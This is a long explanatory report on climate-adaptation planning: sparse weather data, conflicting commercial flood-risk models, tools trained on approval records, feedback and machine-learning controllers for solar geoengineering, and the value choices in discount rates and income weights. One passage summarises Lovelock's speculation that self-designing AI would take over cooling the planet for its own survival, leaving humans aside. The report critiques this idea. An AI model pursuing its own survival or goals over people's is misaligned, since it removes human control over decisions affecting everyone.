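Africa has the world's sparsest network of weather stations. It has an eighth of the recommended density of stations that meet international standards, and fewer reporting stations than Germany, according to Eos' *Building Better Weather Networks*. Yet extreme weather affected at least 13 million people there in 2025, and floods were the most frequently reported hazard, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) in *Extreme weather and climate events impact millions in Africa in 2025* (2026).

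In the poorest countries and small island states, only 9% of the surface weather stations needed and 13% of the upper-air stations, which usually send up balloons, are reporting to the agreed standard. Across 39 fragile and conflict-affected states, just seven surface stations are reporting. These figures come from the *Annual Programme Narrative Progress Report* (2026) of the Systematic Observations Financing Facility (SOFF), a UN fund that pays for weather stations.

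Experiments by the European weather centre suggest that new observations could cut forecast errors by more than 30% in parts of Africa with little data, and by up to 20% in the Pacific islands. The Systematic Observations Financing Facility (SOFF) has an interest in this result, since it raises money for stations. The experiments tested weather forecasts, so they don't show how much the new observations would improve a plan for 2080.

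For long-term plans, the main problem with the data is that records are too short. Engineers often design defences for a flood that has a 1% chance of happening each year. A river gauge that has worked for 20 years has only an 18% chance of having recorded such a flood, so engineers usually have to estimate the flood's height from records of smaller ones. Where there is no gauge, they don't have those records either.

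Satellites and statistical methods can fill some of these gaps. Satellite images show how people use the land and how far some past floods spread. A program can also learn how rainfall, slope and soil affect the flow of rivers that have gauges, then estimate the flow of rivers that don't.

These estimates can be very poor. *National‐Scale Flood Hazard Data Unfit for Urban Risk Management* (Schubert, Mach and Sanders) describes a method that pools gauges from similar river basins and applies their flood pattern elsewhere. Its estimates of extreme flows were off by about 80% on average worldwide, and by more than 300% in some places with little data. Those figures date from 2015, and newer machine-learning methods may well do better. Satellites and aircraft also measure the height of the ground, but even some of the leading elevation maps can be wrong by up to a metre (Steinberg, *Why Vendors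 Disagree*, 2026). A metre is more than any rise in the main range of the Met Office and Bristol study's projections for UK sea level by 2100.

Researchers can test a gap-filling program by hiding some river gauges from it and comparing its estimates with those gauges' readings. The test should hide all the gauges in a region, because a program estimating one hidden gauge in Germany can use many more nearby readings than it would have in Chad. Even if the program does well, researchers still can't check its estimates for rivers that have no gauges.

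Only new measurements can fully fix this problem, and collecting them is slow. By April 2026, the Systematic Observations Financing Facility (SOFF) had approved $126 million for stations and training in 23 countries. Rwanda went from one station that met the standard to four. In Mozambique, surveyors rejected a planned site because a nearby building cast a shadow over it, and in Cabo Verde a flood damaged existing stations. A station that opens in 2027 will not have a 50-year record until 2077. Until then, planners need wide safety margins or adaptive plans.

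### Models that disagree about the same place

Companies now sell governments and other customers estimates of climate risk for individual buildings and roads. In a study for a network of large investors, Steinberg asked six of these companies about eleven points on the A4 toll road near Paris, which follows the Seine and the Marne. Steinberg asked whether water would reach each point in a flood with a 1% yearly chance around the middle of the century, if emissions are very high.

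All six companies predicted flooding at one of the eleven points, just upstream of a flood-control structure. Their agreement across the eleven points was 0.008, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample was small. The test was also strict, because a company that predicted a millimetre of water counted as disagreeing with one that predicted none.

A larger comparison also found big differences. For *A Risk Professional's Guide to Physical Risk Assessments* (2025), the Global Association of Risk Professionals (GARP) asked 13 companies to assess the same 100 properties. GARP compared eight companies' flood damage estimates in pairs and found correlations from 0.2 to 0.9, where 1 means that two sets of estimates rise and fall together perfectly. GARP calls the results indicative because it sent a single questionnaire and did not work through the details with each company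 as a client would.

Some of the causes of the companies' disagreement were basic. GARP specified one high-emissions scenario, but the companies' figures for warming by 2100 under it ranged from 3.2°C to 5.7°C. In a separate test of how they locate buildings, one company placed a well-known Boston store in Atlanta, 1,507 kilometres from the median of the companies' answers (Paisley, 2025, *Comparing Climate Risk Vendors*).

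#### Similar totals, different streets

Models can give similar totals for a region but differ on which places in it are at risk. Schubert and colleagues compared national flood maps from First Street, an American risk-data company, with their own more detailed model of Los Angeles County. For a flood with a 1% yearly chance, they found 495,000 people at risk using First Street's maps and 425,000, or 14% fewer, using the local model. But only 24% of the land that flooded in at least one model flooded in both.

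For example, suppose two models each identify 100 homes in a town as at risk of flooding, but only 39 homes appear in both sets. Their totals match exactly, but the models agree on just 24% of the 161 homes that appear in at least one set.

The two sources' estimates of the people and property at risk in the county's towns and cities typically differed by a factor of four or more. They also often disagreed about which social groups were most exposed, so a planner choosing which neighbourhood to protect first could get opposite answers. The researchers built the local model themselves, so the disagreement alone doesn't prove that First Street was wrong. But local detail matters, since adding more than 150,000 street drains to the local model cut its count of people at risk by about a third.

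#### Checking models against real losses

Records of real losses can settle some of these disputes. *Validation and Comparison of U.S. Loss Estimates from Catastrophe Flood Models* (Dusseau, Zobel and Schwalm, 2026) compares model estimates with claims paid by the US government's flood insurance programme since 1978, adjusted for inflation and growth in the number of policies. The programme's losses averaged $1.74 a year for every $1,000 of cover. The average estimate from the three models the programme uses to set prices was $1.80, less than 4% higher.

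The match is less exact than it looks. One of the three, KatRisk, was about 14% too low when taken alone, and claims since 2000 averaged $2.37. Still, an error of that size is small beside the differences between models in Florida:

| Model | Expected yearly flood loss per $1,000 of cover in Florida |
|---|---|
| Karen Clark & Company | $0.17 |
| Florida Public Flood Loss Model | $1.81 |
| Aon | $2.20 |
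| Verisk | $2.26 |
| KatRisk | $2.75 |

The modellers did not all use the same list of properties, but that is unlikely to explain why one estimate is less than a tenth of any other. Dusseau and colleagues point out that Karen Clark & Company assumes less damage at a given water depth and uses a simpler method for storm surges.

The similarity of the four totals also gives little assurance that the models are accurate for particular places. The researchers compared three pairs of models by zip code. Aon's model and the Florida public model agreed best, but one model's estimates explained only 47% of the variation in the other's. In some zip codes, one model's estimate of the yearly loss was near zero and another's was near $100 per $1,000 of cover. A state could use the better models to budget for flood losses, but a council shouldn't use any one of them to choose between streets.

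More computing can't show which model is right. Standards would help if they made companies report the same measures for the same amount of warming and publish their methods. Correcting the input data can also help a great deal. Pollack, Srikrishnan and colleagues (2026) found in *Unrefined national building inventories can mislead risk assessments and decisions* that simple corrections, especially to buildings' locations, brought flood-risk rankings almost into line with rankings from high-quality local data. Improving the data further requires measuring the drains, the ground and the losses.

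Some disagreement will remain because nobody can observe the floods of 2050. Steinberg argues that differences between sound methods are valuable because they show a range of possible futures. But a planner who buys from one company or relies on a single national system model won't see that range.

### Records of decisions instead of outcomes

Suppose a council trains a program on 10,000 old applications for houses near a river, each marked as approved or refused. Officers approved 8,000 of them, and 400 of those houses later flooded, but the records don't show what happened after each decision. A program that copied every decision would score 100% in testing and would approve all 400 houses again. It would be useful for predicting officers' next decision but not for deciding where houses should go.

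England's proposed standard would not close this gap. It defines what information to record when someone submits an application and when the council decides. It does not cover whether anyone then built the house or whether it flooded.

The workshop on permitting showed how approval can become the measure of success. Paces analysed thousands of old documents to work out what makes an environmental report effective, and its tool now produces a first draft in under 20 minutes instead of 2 to 12 weeks. When someone asked about its record, McWalter said a few clients' projects had won local approval. Approval is a sensible measure for a company that wants to build a solar farm, but an environmental regulator also needs to know whether a nearby stream stayed clean.

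Another audience member worried that permits would become checkboxes, when their purpose is to consult the public before deciding. McWalter replied that he saw the main purpose as helping projects that meet the rules get built quickly. Nally and colleagues list a related danger, that automation could entrench an existing process's faults instead of fixing them.

Long-run outcomes seldom reach the planning file because the office's work on an application largely ends with the decision, while the damage may come decades later and appear only in the records of an insurer or a water company. A refused project has no outcome to record. If officers refused the most dangerous sites, the houses that were built will have flooded less often than the refused ones would have, and a program trained on them will underestimate the danger. A dry house also doesn't show that approving it was wise, because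 a house with a 1% yearly chance of flooding has an 82% chance of staying dry for 20 years.

Fixing this defect requires new measurements, but standards can make them cheaper. A council could give every approved building a permanent reference number, which insurers and flood agencies would use when they record damage. The English standard could add a third point for collecting data, perhaps ten years after completion. Such records can be very useful. Without the American insurance claims, for example, Dusseau and colleagues could have shown only that the models differed.

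### When a tool makes poor data worse

Supporters of AI planning can reply that officials already decide on the same poor data. A health minister has to choose a site for a new hospital even if the nearby river has no gauge. The World Bank's *Leveraging data and Artificial Intelligence for climate-smart decision-making in government* says much climate data is free, but governments often lack people who can process it. The bank built a prototype that combines data on extreme weather, air quality and night-time lights, and uses a language model to suggest investments for each region. The bank says the AI made the analysis more accurate but gives no figures.

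The reply is a good answer to anyone who would reject a tool merely because its data is poor. A tool that reads every available record and lists what is missing should help an official who would otherwise have read three reports. But officials who know there is no gauge can allow for that by asking older residents how high the water came, or by raising the building an extra metre. A tool makes matters worse when it gives one precise number without disclosing the gap, because officials then see no reason to take these precautions.

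Suppose the minister is choosing between two hospital sites, and the ground floor will be 0.6 metres above the ground at either. The tool estimates how deep the water would be in a flood with a 1% yearly chance, with errors that follow a bell curve:

| Site | Estimated depth | Typical error | Chance that this flood reaches the ground floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, no river gauge | 0.3 m | 1.5 m | 42% |
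| South, long gauge record | 0.5 m | 0.1 m | 16% |

If the tool reports only the estimated depths, the minister will choose the north site. If it also reports the errors in those estimates, using the same data, the minister will see that the south site is clearly safer.

In Steinberg's study of commercial products from seven companies, no company measured how far the climate models behind its estimates agreed, although about half gave a range of outcomes. Most mapped floods in squares 90 metres across, and a few used much finer maps in some regions. Steinberg warns that finer detail doesn't necessarily make a prediction more accurate.

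A government could buy only tools that report a range with every estimate, along with the distance to the nearest gauge and the number of years of readings. Officials could then install the next gauges where the ranges are widest.

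## Could AI guide solar geoengineering?

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by deliberately reflecting some sunlight back to space, whereas sea walls and drains help people live with a changing climate. Whoever started it might have to keep adjusting it for a century or more. Software already makes these adjustments in climate simulations and meets its temperature targets well, but it uses simple arithmetic instead of machine learning.

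### The proposal and where it stands in 2026

The most common proposal is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide or another material about 20 kilometres up, where it would form a thin haze of reflective particles. Large volcanic eruptions cool the planet in the same way. Reflecting about 1% of incoming sunlight would return the average temperature to its pre-industrial level, according to Waxman, Spector and colleagues in *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements* (2026). They work for Stardust, an Israeli company developing such a system, so they have an interest in its adoption.

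Climate models consistently project that the haze could start to cool the planet within months. Their rainfall projections differ, and for some regions they differ even on whether rainfall would increase or decrease (Lazard, 2026, *Planetary Power*).

Nobody has yet tried to cool the whole planet, but interest is growing. Stardust has raised $75 million and wants governments as customers (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). A smaller venture, Make Sunsets, sells "cooling credits" and has 13 months of cash left (Kloosterman, 2026, *What happened to Make Sunsets?*). In October, more than 250 researchers, advocates and funders met in Reykjavik for a three-day summit on intervening in the climate (Heatmap News, 2026, *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland*). International rules have not kept up. Countries have proposed two resolutions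 on the subject at the UN Environment Assembly, but the assembly adopted neither.

### How a feedback controller works

A government would have to keep injecting particles and adjusting the dose, because the particles fall out of the air within a few years and greenhouse gases keep building up. Each tonne also cools less as the dose grows. In the 150-year simulations in *Exploring divergent long-term stratospheric aerosol injection scenarios* (Lee, Tilmes and Bednarz, 2026), one degree of cooling took about 9.5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year in the first 50 years and 13.4 million in the last 50.

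The engineers Douglas MacMartin and Ben Kravitz have called this "one of the most critical engineering design and control challenges ever considered", a remark that *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (2019) quotes in suggesting that AI could help. MacMartin, Kravitz and others had already built a controller without AI. It works like a thermostat that checks the temperature once a year:

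1. Researchers set three targets: the average temperature of the Earth, the difference between the northern and southern hemispheres, and the difference between the equator and the poles.
2. After each simulated year, the controller measures how far each temperature is from its target.
3. It uses the gap in the global average to set the total injection for the next year, which it first divides between 15° north and 15° south.
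4. If one hemisphere is too warm, it moves some of the injection to that side.
5. If the poles are too warm, it moves some outwards to 30° north and south.
6. The simulation runs for another year, and the controller repeats the steps.

The total comes from a planned amount, based on the expected warming, and two corrections. With invented numbers, in millions of tonnes and degrees Celsius, the rule might be:

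next year's injection = planned amount + 5 × this year's gap + 5 × sum of all the gaps so far

Suppose the planned injection is 4 million tonnes, this year was 0.1°C too warm, and the gaps so far add up to 0.3°C. The controller adds 0.5 million tonnes for this year's gap and 1.5 million for the accumulated gap, so it injects 6 million tonnes in total.

The last term corrects a plan that is always slightly wrong. If each degree of cooling takes 10 million tonnes a year and the plan is 1 million tonnes too low, the world ends up 0.1°C too warm. Correcting only for this year's gap would reduce it to about 0.07°C and no further, because the correction shrinks with the gap. The sum keeps growing as long as the world is too warm, so it eventually closes the gap.

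### A simulated deployment from 2035 to 2069

Richter, Visioni and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Responses and Impacts of Solar climate intervention on the Earth system*, tested this controller in a detailed American climate model. In the simulation, injection began in 2035 at a height of about 21.5 kilometres, with moderate greenhouse gas emissions. The controller had to keep the global average at about 1.5°C above its pre-industrial level, and the other two temperatures at their values for 2020–2039. They ran the simulation ten times with slightly different starting conditions to account for differences in weather between runs.

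All three temperatures, averaged over the ten runs, stayed very close to their targets. Without injection, the simulated world would have been about 0.9°C warmer in 2050–2069 than in 2020–2039. With it, most places stayed within 0.5°C of their earlier temperature. By 2069 the controller was injecting about 6 million tonnes a year at 15° south, roughly a third as much at both 30° south and 15° north, and almost nothing at 30° north.

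The climate did not fully return to its earlier state, though. Part of the North Atlantic remained too cold, and North America and parts of Antarctica remained slightly too warm. Global rainfall fell below its earlier level. Northern South America and South Africa became drier, while India became wetter. The controller had no rainfall target, so it did not correct these changes.

Other models need different doses in different places. A British model with the same kinds of target needed most of the injection at 30° north and south. The controller can compensate for some of these differences because it responds to measured temperatures, so the planned amounts only have to be roughly right.

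#### Two climates that meet the same targets

Lee and colleagues found a more serious problem when they ran the American model for 150 years, with carbon dioxide rising by 1% a year. Two of their simulations had the same three targets and four injection sites, and differed only in the planned injection amounts. One plan included a forecast of how the differences between hemispheres and between the equator and the poles would change, while the other left these entirely to the yearly corrections.

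Both simulations met their targets well, but they ended in different climates. The first injected mostly at 15° south, and the Atlantic current that carries warm water north kept weakening, though more slowly than without injection. The second gradually shifted its injections to 30° north and south, and the current kept its strength.

In each version, the controller's choice of where to inject changed the climate in a way that reinforced that choice. A weaker current brings less heat north, so the northern hemisphere cools and the controller moves more of the injection south, where it protects the current less. The researchers ran each version only once, in a single model, so the result may not apply to the real Atlantic. But it shows that a controller can meet every target while the climate changes in a way that matters greatly to Europe. A 35-year simulation might have been too short to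 reveal the change.

### What machine learning adds

Researchers have tested all of the following methods only in simulations.

The oldest idea is to replace the fixed rule with one found by reinforcement learning, as in the sea-wall studies. *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2019) proposed training a program this way on an emulator of a climate model. Emulators of injection can be very narrow; the one in *Kicking the Can Down the Road* (2024) is designed to be accurate for only one control strategy and one emissions path.

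Machine learning can also add local detail to climate models, which typically divide the world into squares about 100 kilometres across, too coarse for a farmer or a dam operator. *Precipitation diffusion downscaling and application to out-of-distribution simulations* (2026) estimates finer rainfall patterns, with and without injection, using the same kind of AI that generates images. But this method can't correct a coarse model that puts the monsoon in the wrong place.

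#### A learned cooling pattern

Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026) describe the most ambitious recent test in *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*. They warmed the oceans in a simple atmospheric model by 4°C, then let a program cool the sea surface in five bands at different latitudes. The model's code lets the program calculate how a small change in each band would affect land temperatures. Because weather is chaotic, these calculations become unreliable beyond about two weeks. The program chose the best cooling for the next eight days, moved forward eight days and chose again, repeating this for two simulated years.

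It removed about 92% of the warming on land. The effect on rainfall depended on its objective:

| Objective | Where the program cooled most | Tropical rainfall |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the average land temperature | At the equator | Too little, by about as much as the warming had added |
| Restore the temperature of each place on land | Spread across the bands | Almost back to normal |

Neither objective included rainfall, but a detailed temperature target restored it. This is encouraging because the feedback controllers' three broad targets have not. The learned pattern reduced the squared error in rainfall about tenfold, compared with sevenfold for the same amount of cooling spread evenly.

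The test was much easier than the real problem. The program could undo the warming almost directly, by cooling the same sea surface that the researchers had warmed. Real particles would block sunlight rather than remove the heat that greenhouse gases trap, so the cooling can't cancel out the warming everywhere. Dubey and colleagues describe their work as a demonstration of an algorithm on an idealised problem, not an intervention that could be deployed.

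Their results also don't show that a learned controller adjusts the dose better over time. When they replaced the program's changing pattern with its two-year average, the average did just as well. That may be because the warming in their test was constant, so there was little to adjust to. They did not compare the program with the yearly feedback controller, the baseline it would have to beat. A fair test would run both in a detailed climate model that neither was tuned on, with rising emissions, a large volcanic eruption and a year of missing measurements.

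### Which obstacles could better computation reduce?

#### Natural variability

The climate varies so much from year to year that the effects of injection would be hard to see at first. Suppose injection reduces a region's rainfall by 3%, and rainfall normally varies by about 10% from one year to the next. The average over *n* years then has a typical error of 10 ÷ √*n* percent. It would take about 44 years of measurements for the 3% change to be twice this error. If a program could account for half of the variation, for example by allowing for El Niño, the typical yearly variation would fall to 5% and the wait to about 11 years.

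Better statistics can help a great deal, but they can't eliminate the wait. Petchetti and Visioni (2026), in *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies*, trained a program to tell which of five injection strategies a simulated world was using. All five had the same global temperature target. The program needed about 8 to 14 years of data to tell them apart reliably, and at its best it was right 87% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It had to combine temperature, rainfall and sea ice from many regions, because no single measurement was nearly as good. It learned from the same climate model it was tested on, and telling the strategies apart in the real climate would probably be harder.

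If a drought began in the third year, no controller, however sophisticated, could determine whether injection had caused it. Changing the dose in response might mean reacting to random weather.

#### Regional effects

Part of the uncertainty about regional effects comes from differences between models, and faster computers and better emulators could reduce it. Another part comes from chaotic climate variations that no model can predict decades ahead. Simulations can show the range of likely results for each region, and *Data to evaluate the regional impacts of stratospheric aerosol injection* (Zarakas, Chay and colleagues, 2026) provides detailed local data from such simulations for anyone to examine. But some regions would probably still do worse than others under any strategy, and a program can only choose between strategies if someone specifies how much each region matters.

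#### Sudden stopping

If injection stopped, the particles would disappear within a few years but the greenhouse gases would remain. The warming that the particles had been offsetting would then return much faster than it had built up, which researchers call termination shock. That warming is about 0.9°C in Richter and colleagues' simulation and about 5°C by the end of the 150 years that Lee and colleagues studied, so the danger grows the longer a government relies on injection instead of cutting emissions.

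Waxman and colleagues propose that a system allow a gradual phase-down over years or up to a decade. They also want the particles' effect to fall by nearly two-thirds within a year of a halt and to be negligible after about five years. Particles that vanish quickly let a government end the cooling quickly if something goes wrong, but they leave less time to restart after an accidental halt.

Software could plan the phase-down and warn when supplies were running low. If the software failed, the effects need not be serious, because aircraft could keep delivering last year's dose while engineers fixed it. War, economic collapse or a change of government is more likely to cause a long halt, and better software would not prevent any of them.

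#### No trial at full scale

Small experiments can show how particles form and spread, but they are too small to change the climate, so they can't show how the climate would respond. The Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap*, from an organisation that supports research on injection, illustrates the problem:

| Phase | Time | Cost | Expected cut in uncertainty about cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study existing evidence | 2–3 years | $30–75 million | Not given |
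| Small outdoor experiments | 4–8 years | $70–150 million | About 25% |
| Check how particles spread around the world | 4–11 years | $270 million–$1.14 billion | About 66% |
| Begin cooling and monitor the effects | Ongoing | Not yet estimated | Not given |

No one would find out whether the effects on the climate match the predictions until the last phase, after deployment had begun. The expected cuts in uncertainty apply to how much the particles would cool the planet, and rainfall is harder to predict. More computing could make the early phases cheaper by showing which experiments are worth doing, but it can't replace a trial of the climate effects before deployment.

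A government could start with a very small dose and increase it slowly. This would limit the harm from a mistake but make the effects even harder to distinguish from natural variation.

### Lovelock and Bratton: machines and the planet

James Lovelock, the British scientist who proposed the Gaia hypothesis, expected machines to do far more than adjust a dose. His hypothesis holds that life and its surroundings form a single system that keeps the Earth habitable. In his book *Novacene*, he expected AI to begin designing itself and to become "thousands then millions of times more intelligent than us". He thought these machines, which he called cyborgs, would need temperatures similar to those humans need. They would recognise that plants and other living things keep the climate stable, so they would protect that life and cool the planet for their own survival.

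Lovelock did not expect this to save human civilisation. In his account, people would seem as slow to the cyborgs as plants seem to us. A review in the London Review of Books notes that the book contains no citations and does not discuss the possibility that people might cut emissions fast enough themselves.

His argument depends on the machines' needs matching ours. Even if they needed a cool planet, they might need it cooler than farmers do, and where the rain fell might not matter to them. Machines able to design themselves might also find it easier to build hardware that tolerates heat. And the argument doesn't help with today's controllers, which have no interest in survival and follow whatever target people set.

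Benjamin Bratton, a philosopher of technology at the University of California, San Diego, gives people a larger role. In *Planetary Sapience*, he argues that we know about climate change only because satellites, sensors and computers let us see the Earth as a whole. He thinks that because people have already transformed the planet by accident, they should now do it deliberately, a project he calls the terraforming of Earth. He writes that "the response to anthropogenic climate change will need to be equally anthropogenic". He wants computing to shift from predicting what individuals will do next to keeping the planet habitable, with human and machine intelligence working together.

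Bratton uses "geoengineering" for anything with effects on the scale of the climate, which could include planting vast forests or rebuilding cities, so his case doesn't depend on injecting particles. He is right that climate science depends on computers, but measuring the planet's temperature is much easier than controlling its rainfall. He also calls for "creative governing intelligences" without explaining how they would settle a dispute between two countries. Gardels, in *AI Is The Key To Planetary Self-Awareness*, supports Bratton's idea but recalls the social critic Ivan Illich's warning that managing the global environment would turn into managing people.

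### Could any international body control it fairly?

Hundreds of researchers have signed the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, an open call for governments to reject the technology. They argue that today's international institutions cannot control it fairly, inclusively and effectively. In their view, powerful countries would dominate decisions that poorer countries would have to live with. The signatories therefore want governments to stop funding its development and to ban outdoor experiments and deployment. They also fear that the prospect of a cheap way to cool the planet will weaken efforts to cut emissions.

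Better control software does little to answer this objection. Researchers have simulated targets of 0.5°C, 1°C and 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels, and a controller will aim for whichever one it is given. A hot country might want the lowest, while a cold one that has gained farmland and ice-free ports might want the highest. If they can't agree, each could inject its own particles or try to counteract the other's.

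Computation could help with enforcement, though. Petchetti and Visioni describe earlier work in which a program could identify, within about two years, which of seven latitudes an uncoordinated injection came from. Inspectors could use such a program to support evidence from satellites and aircraft. A lone actor may also be less dangerous than people fear. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the Earth's temperature. The harder case is when several powerful governments can act and want different things.

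Those who favour research reply that refusing to study injection will not make the problem go away. The United Nations now accepts that holding warming to 1.5°C is out of reach. Joshua Elliott, whose programme at the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy organised the Reykjavik summit, told Heatmap News that existing climate efforts can no longer lead to a safe and fair future. Zarakas and colleagues argue more modestly that, as private investment grows, the public needs open research to judge what companies propose and who might be harmed.

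This is a good argument for publishing simulations, which cost little and release nothing into the air. If public funding stopped and private work continued, governments would have to rely on companies such as Stardust for evidence about their own products. The argument is weaker for outdoor experiments and new aircraft, because each step adds equipment, jobs and investors, which make the work harder to stop. The signatories could also answer that governments should restrict private work.

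Governments could support open modelling without funding the equipment for deployment. They could also ask modellers to simulate disagreements between countries, such as two controllers pursuing different targets, or one losing its funding after twenty years. These simulations would show how much damage a failed agreement could do, though not whether countries can share control fairly.

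## Who decides what the tool should aim at?

Before a program can search for plans, somebody has to write its objective. Countries could disagree over the temperature a geoengineering controller should aim for, and people can have the same kind of dispute over a single flood wall. Choosing some of the numbers in the objective looks technical but means deciding political questions, such as how much to spend now on people who will be alive in 2126, or whether £10,000 of damage counts the same in a rich street as in a poor one.

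### How much the future counts

The discount rate has the largest effect on long-horizon decisions. If the yearly rate is *r*, damage that happens in *t* years counts today as:

damage ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*

At a discount rate of 1.4%, a flood that will cause £1 billion of damage in a hundred years counts as about £249 million of damage today. At 3.5% it counts as £32 million, and at 5% as only £8 million. A program that minimises total cost would therefore spend £200 million now to prevent the flood at the lowest rate, but would not spend even £10 million to prevent the same flood at the highest.

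The British government calculates its rate from a few ingredients. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) gives the formula used until this autumn:

rate = impatience + (*μ* × growth) + risk = 0.5% + (1 × 2%) + 1% = 3.5%

Growth is a forecast of how fast people's consumption will rise, and better data can improve it. Impatience is how much less a benefit counts just because it comes later, and setting it is partly a moral judgement. The number *μ* measures how much less an extra pound is worth to someone richer. If people in 2126 are richer than we are, a higher *μ* makes their losses count for less.

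The Treasury recently asked two economists to review these numbers. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, lowered assumed growth to 1.5% and raised *μ* to 1.25. They kept impatience at 0.5%, although they note that some people think it should be zero. They also subtracted 0.5 percentage points for the chance of economic disasters, which make savings more valuable. The result was 1.875%, which they rounded to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidelines. They then added 1 percentage point for the risk of a typical project, which gave 3%.

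Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and used the Budget to confirm the cut from 3.5% to 3%, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works. The Treasury told Reuters (Parashuraman) that the cut should give projects with distant benefits a "fairer hearing".

American discount rates vary by programme and by president. Guidance issued in 2023 specified 2%, but President Trump revoked it by executive order and restored the 2003 version, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. The consultancies Tidal Basin and Michael Baker (2026) say the rate is back at 7% for federal BRIC grants, which pay for protection against disasters such as floods. Yet federal agencies planning water projects used 3.25% in the year to September 2026, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Change in Discount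 Rate for Water Resources Planning* (2026).

This table applies the different rates to damage of 1 billion, in pounds or dollars, in a hundred years:

| Rates | Value today |
|---|---|
| UK until autumn 2026: 3.5%, falling in steps to 2.5% | 51 million |
| Freeman and Groom, standard projects: 3%, falling to 2.25% | 78 million |
| Freeman and Groom, "social insurance" projects: 1.5%, falling to 0.75% | 339 million |
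| US federal water projects: 3.25% | 41 million |
| US BRIC grants: 7% | 1.2 million |

The University of York's announcement confirms only the 3% headline rate, so the UK's final rates for later years may differ from those in the second row. If the rates match, a £60 million wall that prevents only this damage would fail the old test but pass the new one. In the United States, the same damage counts about 35 times as much in one federal programme as in the other.

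The "social insurance" row applies to projects that help most when society is in severe trouble, such as preparations for a pandemic. An ordinary flood wall probably wouldn't qualify, but someone could argue that a barrier protecting the capital should. Winning that argument would more than quadruple the value of preventing the damage, and few improvements in the flood model could raise it that much.

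Freeman and Groom recommend that officials stop testing projects at several discount rates, because the Treasury should have a single view of what counts as a benefit to society. For projects that affect later generations, they want officials to publish the undiscounted costs and benefits over time, so that people can discuss fairness separately. A planning tool could easily show these figures, so that a council would see £1 billion of damage in 2126 as well as the discounted £78 million that goes into the score.

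### Whose losses count for more

Most flood models measure damage in money, so a flooded kitchen in an expensive house counts for more than one in a cheap house. Income weights can correct for this. A common formula multiplies a district's losses by:

(reference income ÷ district's income)^*e*

A higher *e* means stronger concern about inequality. Freeman and Groom consider 1 to 1.5 plausible and recommend 1.25. At 1.25, a pound lost by someone on half the reference income counts about 2.4 times as much as a pound lost by someone on the reference income.

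In this invented example, a council can afford one flood wall. It would prevent £100 million of damage in a rich district, or £45 million in a district where people earn half as much. The rich district's income is the reference.

| *e* | Rich district | Poor district | Who gets the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weighting) | £100m | £45m | Rich district |
| 1 | £100m | £90m | Rich district |
| 1.25 | £100m | £107m | Poor district |
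| 1.5 | £100m | £127m | Poor district |

The choice of district for the wall changes within the range that the experts consider plausible, and flood data cannot show which row to use.

Opponents of weighting can point out that protecting the poor district leaves the town with £55 million more damage. The council could instead protect the rich district, tax it and compensate the poor one, which could leave everyone better off. But this works only if someone pays the compensation. If nobody does, following the unweighted score means the poor district floods and gets nothing in return.

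The UK government's guidance includes income weights, but officials use them inconsistently, according to Freeman and Groom, who recommend making them routine. *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective*, published by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, argues that many US federal agencies could use them too.

Freeman and Groom also recommend using the same number for *e* and *μ*, since both measure how much less a pound is worth to a richer person. A government that cares more about inequality will then do more for poor districts today, but it will also discount the future more heavily as long as it expects later generations to be richer. With growth of 1.5%, raising the number from 1 to 1.5 adds 0.75 percentage points to the discount rate. If climate change left later generations poorer, the same concern about inequality would be a reason to spend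 more on them.

The designers of programs that search for policies have to choose what those programs should aim at. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collective decisions for a planet under pressure*, a chapter of the report by Galaz and colleagues, describes the AI Economist, which used reinforcement learning to design taxes for a simulated economy. Its policy beat several established ones on total welfare and inequality. But before any program can trade welfare against equality, its designers have to decide how much weight to give equality.

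### Showing people the trade-offs

One technical answer is to give the software no weights for the aims. It then keeps every plan that no other plan beats on all the aims, as Project Resilience's land-use program does, and people choose among those plans.

Here is a small example for a coastal town:

| Plan | Homes left at risk | Farmland lost |
|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 400 | None |
| Wall across the harbour mouth | 300 | 50 hectares |
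| Wall around the harbour | 320 | 60 hectares |
| Wide dyke | 100 | 90 hectares |

The program drops the wall around the harbour because the wall across the harbour mouth leaves fewer homes at risk and takes less farmland. It shows the council the three remaining options.

This can reveal compromises that a single score would hide. Suppose the score is the number of homes at risk plus *w* for each hectare lost, and the program picks the plan with the lowest score. The wall across the harbour mouth beats the low wall only if *w* is below 2, and beats the wide dyke only if *w* is above 5. No value of *w* meets both conditions, so the program would never pick the harbour wall. Yet it might be the best plan for a council that cannot obtain more than 50 hectares.

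#### What the set of plans leaves unsettled

The result still depends on which aims are on the list. If the wall across the harbour mouth would put the fishing fleet out of business, residents might prefer the plan that the program dropped. Adding "keep the harbour open" as a third aim would return that plan to the options. But councillors who see only the three remaining plans have no reason to ask about a fourth, and the fishermen may not hear of it either.

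Someone must also decide whose gains and losses the tool counts. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, the British government's guide to assessing proposals, defines social value as value to UK residents. If a wall on the Northern Irish shore of Lough Foyle pushed water towards homes in the Republic of Ireland, a tool using that definition would ignore the damage there. The US government's 2023 guidance recommended taking a global view when setting the geographical scope of an analysis, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, but the government later withdrew the guidance.

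Finally, an official or a program has to choose which plans to show, because the number that survive grows quickly with the number of aims. If a program gives 1,000 plans random, unrelated scores on each aim, about 7 will survive on average with two aims, 29 with three and 157 with five. Real aims are often related, so the numbers will differ, but 157 plans are too many for a committee to compare. They have to be cut to a handful, as NESO does when it prepares six versions of the national energy plan for the minister.

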